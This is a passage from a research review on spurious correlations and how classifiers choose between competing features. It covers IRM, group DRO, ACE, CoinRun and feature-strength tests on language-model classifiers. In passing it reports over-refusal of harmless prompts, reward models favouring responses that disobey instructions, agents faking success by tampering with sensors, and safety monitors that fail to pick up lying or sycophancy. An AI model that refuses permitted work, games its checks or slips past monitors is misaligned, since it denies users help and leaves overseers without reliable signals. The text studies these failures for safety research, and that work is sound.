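The networks also disagreed more on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two networks gave different answers to 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is expected, because the networks made many more mistakes on ObjectNet and two networks can give different wrong answers. But the networks' accuracy also varied more than it would if errors were randomly distributed, according to a statistical test.

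D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, varying only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The models' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models estimated probabilities about equally reliably for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A hospital that compared these two models only on familiar cameras would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

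A much smaller experiment shows that seeds can matter between training examples. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small ReLU networks on two examples, input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1. All of them learned both examples, but their predictions between 0 and 1 varied widely. Inputs in that range are inside the convex hull of the training data but outside its support. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the predictions much more consistent, even though noise of that size almost never moves an input as far as the midpoint.

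### When the seed decides

Experiments with language show that the training data affect how much the seed matters. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit the training examples: moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", but the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't".

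The researchers trained 50 models per dataset, varying only the seed, and all of them were perfect on sentences like those in the training set. Which rule they learned depended on an additional copying task. When this task included no sentences with a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn, none of the 50 models learned the correct rule. With certain mixtures of sentence types, some models consistently followed the correct rule and others the simpler one, scoring close to 100% or 0% on sentences where the rules conflict. Other models kept switching between the rules during training.

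The red and green channels are about equally useful for finding a yellow line on a black background, so small random differences can determine which one a maze agent uses. In DSprites, colour was much easier to learn than shape, so random differences had little effect on which feature a network used. This contrast helps to explain why the maze and DSprites results differ.

Researchers can sometimes predict which rule a network will follow without testing it on inputs where the rules conflict. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to recognise valid strings of brackets. The networks could do this by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the two rules conflict, most networks followed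 one of them, and which one depended on the network's depth, training settings and seed. Networks whose attention patterns tracked the nesting on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the conflicting ones.

Evidence from larger language models is mixed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Average benchmark scores were very similar across seeds, apart from two outliers among the largest models, but the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds again late in training, while smaller models' did not.

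Models with similar benchmark scores can rely on different shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from five random seeds, then finetuned each version with 20 more seeds to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test, but the correlation between a model's use of gender and the actual share of women in different occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

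## Training methods that favour the intended feature

Ordinary training uses only the inputs and their labels. A developer can often also record which hospital or camera each picture came from, mark the pictures that break the spurious correlation, or supply some unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will be used. Methods for steering a classifier towards the intended feature differ mainly in which of these additions they need. Most also need a training set with at least a few exceptions to the correlation.

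### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 950 of 1,000 test photographs show the bird against a matching background of water or land. A rule that uses only the background scores 95% overall but gets all 50 mismatched photographs wrong. Researchers therefore divide the test set into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

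To study this problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, in which the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 184 show a landbird on water and 56 a waterbird on land. The researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Its smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures.

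A ResNet-50 that fitted the Waterbirds training set perfectly scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses training data from several environments, which are sets of examples collected under different conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues, who introduced the method, use the example of classifying pictures of cows and camels. If cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and pasture varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. IRM searches for a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

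This condition is hard to impose exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the network's output, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when making all the logits slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. In effect, the network's level of confidence has to be right in every environment.

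In Coloured MNIST, the best logit for a colour rule is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one training set and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other, so any colour rule incurs a penalty in at least one of them. The best logit for a digit rule is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. But the penalty's weight, λ, must be large for training to favour the digit rule. A colour rule with a compromise logit of 1.73 has a lower total loss, including the penalty, until λ exceeds about 19.

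Networks trained with IRM scored 66.9% on the Coloured MNIST test set, compared with 17.1% after ordinary training. Not using colour lowered their training accuracy to 70.8%.

Despite this score, the theory behind IRM is limited. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds a rule that holds in all environments, but their proof covers only linear models and requires enough sufficiently different environments. For d inputs and a representation that keeps r independent quantities, the theorem requires at least d − r + d/r environments, which is 12 when d = 20 and r = 10. They could not prove an equivalent result for non-linear networks, although two or three environments were enough in their experiments.

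Training with the practical penalty can also fail to find the invariant rule. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Coloured MNIST to two binary features. In one case, the digit matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while colour matches the label 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared error, the invariant rule outputs +0.8 when the digit indicates +1 and −0.8 when it indicates −1, whatever the colour.

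But a rule that outputs 0.96 when colour agrees with the digit and 0.29 when it disagrees also has zero penalty in both environments, and it has a lower training loss than the invariant rule. Both rules always choose the digit's class, so they are equally accurate. If colour matches the label only 10% of the time at test time, the colour-dependent rule's squared error is 0.76 and the invariant rule's is 0.36. According to the paper, practical IRM can generalise worse than ordinary training.

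*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried IRM on a different coloured version of MNIST, with two colours for each label. The researchers divided the training data into environments in two ways, and IRM did no better than ordinary training with either. This would be expected if the two labels had no colours in common, because colour would then predict the label perfectly in every environment, and IRM can only detect a spurious feature if its reliability varies between environments.

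### Weighting known groups

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs to know the spurious feature and its value in every training example. It minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

max over groups g of R_g(f)

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step, it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η·loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence over training.

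Whether this helps depends on how the groups are chosen. In Coloured MNIST, using the two training sets as the groups would help little, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both sets. With one group for each combination of label and colour, a colour rule scores 0% in the groups where the colour is not the usual one for the label, while a perfect digit rule scores about 75% in every group.

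Rebalancing is also difficult with large networks because they can fit every training example, which leaves the loss almost zero in all groups and nothing to rebalance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large weights 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by stopping training after one pass through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds.

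| Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

In the middle column, strong weight decay on its own made the network rely more on the background, as the two-weight example with colour and shape would suggest. It helped discourage shortcuts only when combined with an objective that protects the small groups.

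Small groups are also easier to memorise, so their training loss understates their test loss. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and only 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The change raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy and 93.5% average accuracy, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training.

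Group DRO can work with imperfect group labels. In a CelebA test, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the original groups. It scored 86.7% when given the correct attribute, while ordinary training scored 37.8%.

### Finding the exceptions from a first model's mistakes

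Labelling the spurious feature in every training example takes a lot of work. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid most of it in *Just Train Twice* by relying on networks' tendency to learn the shortcut first. They train a network briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second network on a dataset that repeats those examples many times.

On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Waterbirds on land accounted for 19% of its mistakes, although they are only 1.2% of the training set. The second network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. When the researchers replaced each mistake with a random picture from the same group, this accuracy was almost the same, at 86%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the balance between groups rather than by finding particularly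 informative pictures.

Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose its settings, such as how long to train the first network. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training. With only 119 labelled validation pictures instead of the full set, the method still reached 86.9%, but with half that number it reached 76.0%.

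### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

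"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" concludes that the network's final layer gives the background too much weight. The paper's remedy is to replace that layer with a new one, trained on a small set with equally many examples from each group, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The new layer is a linear classifier, so training it takes minutes even for large networks.

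The Waterbirds network had the advantage of earlier training on ImageNet photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a simple spurious feature in the top half (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a more complex intended feature in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the intended feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the intended feature for all three kinds of picture.

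Hermann and Lampinen found that training can suppress the intended feature, while Tsoy and Konstantinov found that most of it survives. How much survives seems to depend on how complex the feature is, whether the training data contain exceptions, and what the network learned beforehand, which would help to reconcile the two findings.

Retraining only the last layer is not always sufficient. An ordinary ImageNet network followed shape in 21.4% of pictures where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers and report significantly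 better worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods by the group labels they use. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
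| Ordinary training on equal-sized groups | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, to choose settings and train | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The network in the third row came within a few points of the best methods after learning from at most 224 of the 4,795 training pictures, since equal-sized groups in Waterbirds can have at most 56 pictures each. Knowing the groups seems to matter more than how a method uses them. The scores for ordinary training also vary widely with the settings researchers choose, so gains over it are hard to compare between papers.

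The special methods have done less well on other datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven image datasets to compare ordinary training with methods designed for new environments, and found that all of them performed about equally well on average when carefully tuned. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) points out that those datasets were not built around spurious correlations, and that some of their tasks, such as training on photographs and testing on cartoons, may be unreasonable.

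Lynch and colleagues therefore generated 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the simpler tasks, each breed appears against its own typical background in 97% of the pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other, but against another breed's background in the test. In the harder tasks, each pair of breeds appears with a pair of backgrounds, and the test swaps the background pairs. A ResNet-18 scored an average of 63.1% over six such tasks with ordinary training, 63.5% with group DRO and 60.6% with IRM. Three methods that make a network's internal features more alike across environments averaged between 70.5% and 71.9%.

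The differences between methods are therefore real but depend on the dataset. Group DRO gained almost nothing here, possibly because every test picture shows a combination of breed and background missing from the training data, so the method had no training examples of those combinations to give more weight.

### Several classifiers for one training set

If every training square is green and every training circle is red, none of these methods can recover the shape rule from the labelled data alone. Colour is equally reliable in every environment, the groups of red squares and green circles are empty, and a first model that follows colour makes no mistakes to learn from. Retraining the last layer would work only with labelled red squares or green circles from another source.

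Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), or DivDis, trains a network with several output layers, called heads, on both labelled and unlabelled pictures. All heads learn to classify the labelled pictures correctly, while a penalty pushes their predictions on the unlabelled ones towards statistical independence. One head may then classify by colour and another by shape. A person can choose between the heads by labelling a few of the pictures on which they disagree. D-BAT, a similar method by Pagliardini and colleagues (2022), pushes its classifiers to disagree on every unlabelled picture.

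The effect of both penalties depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures on which the candidate rules conflict. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unlabelled pictures are red squares or green circles, and that both shapes and both colours are equally common. The colour and shape rules disagree on those 100. Statistically independent rules would disagree on 500, so DivDis pushes the heads to disagree on another 400 pictures that both rules classify the same way. D-BAT pushes them to disagree on all of the other 900. When the features are balanced, DivDis therefore fits best at a mix rate of 50%, and D-BAT fits best at 100%.

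Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI use the term "concept extrapolation" for the wider task of carrying a concept from labelled training data over to new, unlabelled data in which features that used to match no longer always do. The company's HappyFaces benchmark tests the first step of this task. In its labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written across them and other faces have "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations, and an algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word.

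The test set contains the four combinations in equal numbers. Two classifiers that both read the word would score 100% on the word and 50% on the expression, so a method can average 75% without separating the two features. Aligned AI's own method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. Low mix rates are the harder and more useful case, because a developer may have few conflict inputs at first.

### Selective disagreement

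Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe an algorithm that asks for disagreement on only some of the unlabelled pictures. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. With two heads and the classes "square" and "circle", it works as follows:

1. Both heads learn to classify the labelled pictures correctly.
2. For each unlabelled picture, the algorithm multiplies head 1's probability for "square" by head 2's probability for "circle". It does the same with the classes exchanged.
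3. It selects the k pictures with the highest product for each of these two combinations.
4. It treats the combination as the correct answer for the selected pictures, trains both heads on it, and ignores the remaining pictures.
5. It repeats this with the next batch, using the updated heads.

For the first combination, the extra loss is

(1/k) Σ [ ℓ(square | x, head 1) + ℓ(circle | x, head 2) ]

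where the sum runs over the k selected pictures and ℓ is the cross-entropy. If the heads give "square" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for a red square, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. For an ordinary green square with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 it is only 0.09, so the algorithm selects the red square first. Training then enlarges the small disagreement that was already there.

The user sets a minimum mix rate, which determines k. With 64 unlabelled pictures per batch and a minimum of 10%, the algorithm selects three for each combination. Daniels and colleagues prove that the true pair of rules achieves the lowest possible loss if the minimum for each combination does not exceed its true rate. This does not guarantee that training will find the true pair, because other pairs may achieve the same loss.

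The comparison used six datasets in which the spurious feature always matched the label, including versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with the exceptions removed, and mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, and ACE with a minimum of 50% did best when it was 50% or higher. The second version did poorly when the true rate was below 50%. DivDis and D-BAT each got its best results near the mix rate its penalty assumes.

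Another test used ordinary Waterbirds, where the labelled data contain some exceptions. The columns show, in order, the average accuracy of the head assigned to the bird, the average accuracy of the head assigned to the background, and the worst-group accuracy for the bird.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
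| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage is on the background, which suggests that its two heads separated the features more cleanly. Its lead over DivDis in the worst group is small compared with the DivDis score's standard deviation of 8 points. Both scores are well below the 91.4% that group DRO achieved with a group label for every training picture. Aligned AI employs two of the authors and partly funded the study, so independent comparisons would make the ranking more certain.

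A user who does not know the mix rate can run ACE with several minimums and pick the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This worked well on artificial pictures and moderately well on more realistic ones. However, the researchers chose the cut-off for "noticeably" using the true mix rates, which a real user would not have.

### Choosing a reward in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent's goal. They used an earlier form of ACE on *CoinRun*, the video game in which agents learn to run to the right because the coin is always there during training. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any rewards. ACE compared pictures from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded pictures from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand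 end.

A person could then look at one typical picture for each candidate reward and choose the coin. After further training with this reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 new levels. A "prudent" agent that pursued the average of both rewards, without human choice, collected it in 65.4%. The standard agent collected it in 59.1%, barely more than the 55.5% for a simple program that always moves or jumps to the right.

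Unlike the standard agent, this agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, so its goal had changed. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It also had extra practice in levels with moved coins, which may account for some of the improvement.

### What the choice between candidates requires

These methods need unlabelled conflict inputs before the classifier goes into use. If the unlabelled pictures include no red squares or green circles, a head that follows colour and a head that follows shape give the same answers on all of them, and forcing the heads to disagree can only introduce errors. Including such pictures means the task is no longer pure extrapolation, because the training data then contains the new combinations, though without labels.

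One of the heads also has to learn the intended rule. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can learn to disagree based on an unrelated feature, such as the picture's brightness, while still classifying all the labelled examples correctly. More heads can learn more rules, but with two classes, the number of ways F heads can disagree is 2^F − 2, which rises from 2 for two heads to 30 for five. The experiments used two heads and datasets with two obvious features.

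Finally, someone has to know the right answer for at least one conflict input. That is easy for a red square but can be hard when the spurious feature is the evidence people normally rely on. Daniels and colleagues tested a case like this, where a model had to tell real successes from ones an agent had faked by tampering with the sensors. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, but a method that used examples of failed tampering, in which the sensor readings are inconsistent, did best.

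## Competing features in classifiers built on language models

Developers now often build a classifier on a large pretrained model instead of training a network from scratch. A language model pretrained on a lot of Spanish and computer code has learned much more than a small network trained only on green squares and red circles, but the data used to train the classifier can be just as ambiguous. If all the code examples have Spanish comments and names and all the prose examples are in English, a rule that detects Spanish and a rule that detects code fit the labels equally well.

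In 2026, a researcher trained a language model on such data, using an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The classifier learned to sort by language, putting Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, and English code in the same class as English prose.

### 1,326 contests between features

The researcher repeated the test with 37 features of text. Some affect the whole passage, such as its language or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Some concern style, such as confident or hedged wording. Others concern content, such as false claims, harmful advice, or sycophancy (going along with a user's mistake). A few are arbitrary marks, such as a single planted word.

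Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 could be combined in all four ways. The researcher ran each of these pairs in both directions, for example Spanish code against English prose and then English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Both classes covered the same topics.

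The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, and compared two ways of turning it into a classifier. Finetuning adjusted the model's weights until it answered "X" or "Y" correctly after each training passage. Probing left the model unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations (the numbers its units output). The main probe received the activations averaged over the whole passage.

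### Feature strength

Suppose that features A and B conflict in a passage, and that the classifier gives probability p to the label that A points to. The log-odds in favour of A are ln(p/(1 − p)), in units called nats. The researcher averaged the log-odds over the two kinds of conflict passage to get D(A, B), which is positive if the classifier follows A. Each feature then receives a single number s, its feature strength, chosen so that across all pairs

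D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

as closely as possible. Chess ratings work similarly, with one number per player and the difference between two numbers predicting the result of a game.

For example, suppose a classifier groups Spanish prose with Spanish code with 99.75% probability (log-odds of 6), and English code with English prose with 98.2% probability (log-odds of 4). On average, language beats code by 5 nats, which is consistent with a strength of 8 for language and 3 for code. If lying had a strength of 1, we would expect code to beat lying by 2 nats, a probability of about 88%. Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding 10 to every strength would not change the predictions.

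To test the idea, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. The predictions had an R² of 0.74 for finetuning and 0.85 for probes, and the predicted winner was correct in 92.4% and 96.5% of pairs. The results were also almost completely transitive. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with finetuning and 99.7% with probes, compared with 50% by chance.

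Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. This is a problem for safety monitors trained on correlated data. Ignorance can't fully explain why lying was weak, though a model this small may not know that a claim is false. In one test, every sentence of a passage was an absurd lie, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides, and the classifier still relied on the flat tone. Making the losing feature more extreme moved finetuned classifiers towards it by 3.7 nats on average and probes by only 0.22. Among the probes, this changed which feature won in one of 663 pairs.

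### Why a probe follows the larger signal

A short calculation explains the results for probes. Suppose that a passage's average activations are m + u + v for Spanish code and m − u − v for English prose, where the vector u represents language and v represents code. A simple probe scores passages along the difference between the two classes, the direction u + v. Spanish prose has the activations m + u − v, so its score relative to the midpoint m is

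(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

The feature with the longer vector determines the classification, and the squared length of a feature's vector acts as its strength. If the vectors are perpendicular with lengths 3 and 1, Spanish prose scores 8 and Spanish code scores 10. The ratio of these scores, 0.8, is the same as the red square's ratio in the two-weight classifier, where colour had size 3 and shape had size 1.

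The measurements fit this account well for probes, even for features as odd as a random string of characters, but less well for finetuning. The rank correlation between a feature's finetuning strength and its effect on the average activations was 0.63, although it rose to 0.85 for activations at the last position in the prompt, just before the model answers. Finetuned models responded especially strongly to planted marks, possibly because a model's attention can pick out a single word, whereas averaging over a passage dilutes that word's effect.

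### Naming the intended feature

A language model can also receive a description of the task. In another experiment, the training labels still fit both features, but the prompt specified which one to use, for instance with an instruction to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else.

Naming a feature in the instruction moved finetuned classifiers towards it in a large majority of cases, including most of those in which it had been losing. However, classifiers relied slightly less on some of the strongest features when these were named. Probes barely changed. The instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it, but it had little effect on the passage activations that the probe reads, even though it changed the model's answer.

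Some results improved with size. In Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, all the safety-related features were stronger under finetuning, harmfulness considerably and the others less so. Naming the feature now worked even for lying. Probes again improved less. But the ranking of features changed little with size or model family. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rankings from four other models with 7 to 32 billion weights correlated with the small model's at 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for finetuning.

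### Where a single number fails

Reversing the correlation between two features sometimes changed which one the classifier learned, so strength is not all that matters. A model finetuned to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to classify by mood, but when the passages were confident and sad or hedged and happy, it learned to classify by confidence. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which feature was learned. These changes usually involved features whose representations overlapped in the model, but many overlapping pairs showed no change, and the researcher found no rule that predicts which pairs will. The changes almost never occurred with probes, as the calculation implies, because replacing v with −v leaves |u|² − |v|² unchanged.

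When two features had similar strengths, finetuning gave unstable results. About 40% of these runs learned neither feature and gave nearly every passage the same label. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier learned.

Another test added one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, to the training set. For the squares and circles, this would mean adding red squares and testing on green circles. The classifier got the remaining combination right in 69% of pairs, but it consistently failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. A developer who supplies one kind of counterexample therefore cannot assume the classifier will handle the other.

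The researcher says that nobody reviewed the code in detail and that the generated passages were not checked extensively. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The models agree with one another, so the rankings are unlikely to be mere noise. Their agreement is weaker evidence against a flaw in the passages, because all the models read the same ones.

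### Reward models and the GENIES benchmark

In an earlier study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found similar problems in reward models. They trained classifiers to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, and tested them across 69 changes between training and test data. The models seemed at first to generalise very well. LLaMA-30B, finetuned only on Python programming, judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy.

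Other tests separated instruction-following from qualities that usually accompany it. The models often chose a disobedient response if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and an accurate answer when the instruction was to give an inaccurate one. They chose correctly on 66% of test examples, but made the same choice as a much cruder rule on 70%. That rule picks the response to which the pretrained model assigns the higher probability.

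Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship (a correlation of 0.2) between how well that rule fitted the training data and how much models followed it. A stronger relationship would be expected if the rule were an ordinary shortcut learned from the training labels. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text are more salient to a model, though they call their evidence for this weak. The stable rankings of feature strength are compatible with that idea, since they also suggest that much of the preference exists before finetuning.

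The 15 hardest changes became the GENIES benchmark. The best method, much like a probe, classified responses by the direction between the average activations for good and bad ones. It achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the crude rule, and ordinary finetuning achieved about a twelfth. On 6 of the 15 tests, even the best method was close to chance or worse. Probes did better than finetuning here, whereas finetuning was easier to steer in the feature-strength experiments. The two results are compatible because GENIES measured how well each method generalised without a prompt naming the right feature to learn.

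Later work found related problems in preference models, which predict the response people will prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how strongly surface features of responses correlate with human choices and with the models' choices. It warns that a model can turn a modest correlation in its training data into a much stronger preference.

### Do larger language models rely less on shortcuts?

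In GENIES, larger models (up to 30 billion weights) did better when the subject or format changed greatly, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with sentence structure in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They finetuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. For example, facts about countries might always follow one sequence of verbs, adverbs and nouns, and facts about musical genres another. They then put facts into a pattern from a different subject area, or kept the pattern and replaced key words with their opposites.

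| Model size | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject | Usual pattern, opposite words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The figures measure how accurately the models completed the original fact. Larger models were no less dependent on sentence patterns, and changing the meaning of the sentence had almost no effect. However, accuracy on ordinary paraphrases within the same subject area rose with model size, from 0.53 to 0.84.

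Commercial models also pick up accidental cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said no and then gave 13 as the right answer. The researchers traced such errors in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to about 250 examples that corrected questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In new training runs, removing the corrections or adding similar questions about true inventions made this error less common, which is good evidence that the examples caused it.

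Murray and colleagues built an automated search for such failures and ran it on several leading models of late 2025, producing 75 prompts for each model and type of failure. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly refused 1% of its harmless prompts, while the smaller Sonnet 4.5 refused 100%. But Opus wrote unnecessary code for 32% of the prompts testing for that failure, compared with 15% for Sonnet. The search looks for prompts that cause trouble, so these figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use. The two models may also have had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that the more capable model in a family can be worse on some accidental cues.

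### Vision models and unusual backgrounds

The evidence that size helps is stronger for vision models. CLIP models are trained to match pictures with their captions, and can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a flamingo". Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal against usual and unusual backgrounds for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The table compares models trained on the same two billion captioned pictures, from smallest to largest.

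| CLIP model | Usual backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Better training data reduced the drop as much as a larger model did. A ViT-L/14 trained on a smaller but more carefully filtered set of pictures had a drop of only 9.4 points. Adding more pictures did not reliably help.

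These drops overstate the effect of the background. Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly, so some of the photographs may be hard for other reasons. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. For one CLIP model, the gap between the two sets of photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. If cutting out the animals removed all the background information, the background accounted for a little under half of the gap.

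The choice of test pictures also affects comparisons between types of model. Networks trained only on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP on these animal photographs. But *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers on a different collection of misleading pictures. Larger CLIP models did better there too.

### A complete correlation between bird and background

None of the CLIP models in these tests had been finetuned on data with a deliberate shortcut. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) trained classifiers on CLIP using the standard Waterbirds data and a version without the exceptions, which are birds on mismatched backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

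| Classifier built on CLIP | 95% correlation | Complete correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Class descriptions only, no training | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Linear probe | 61.6% | 24.5% |
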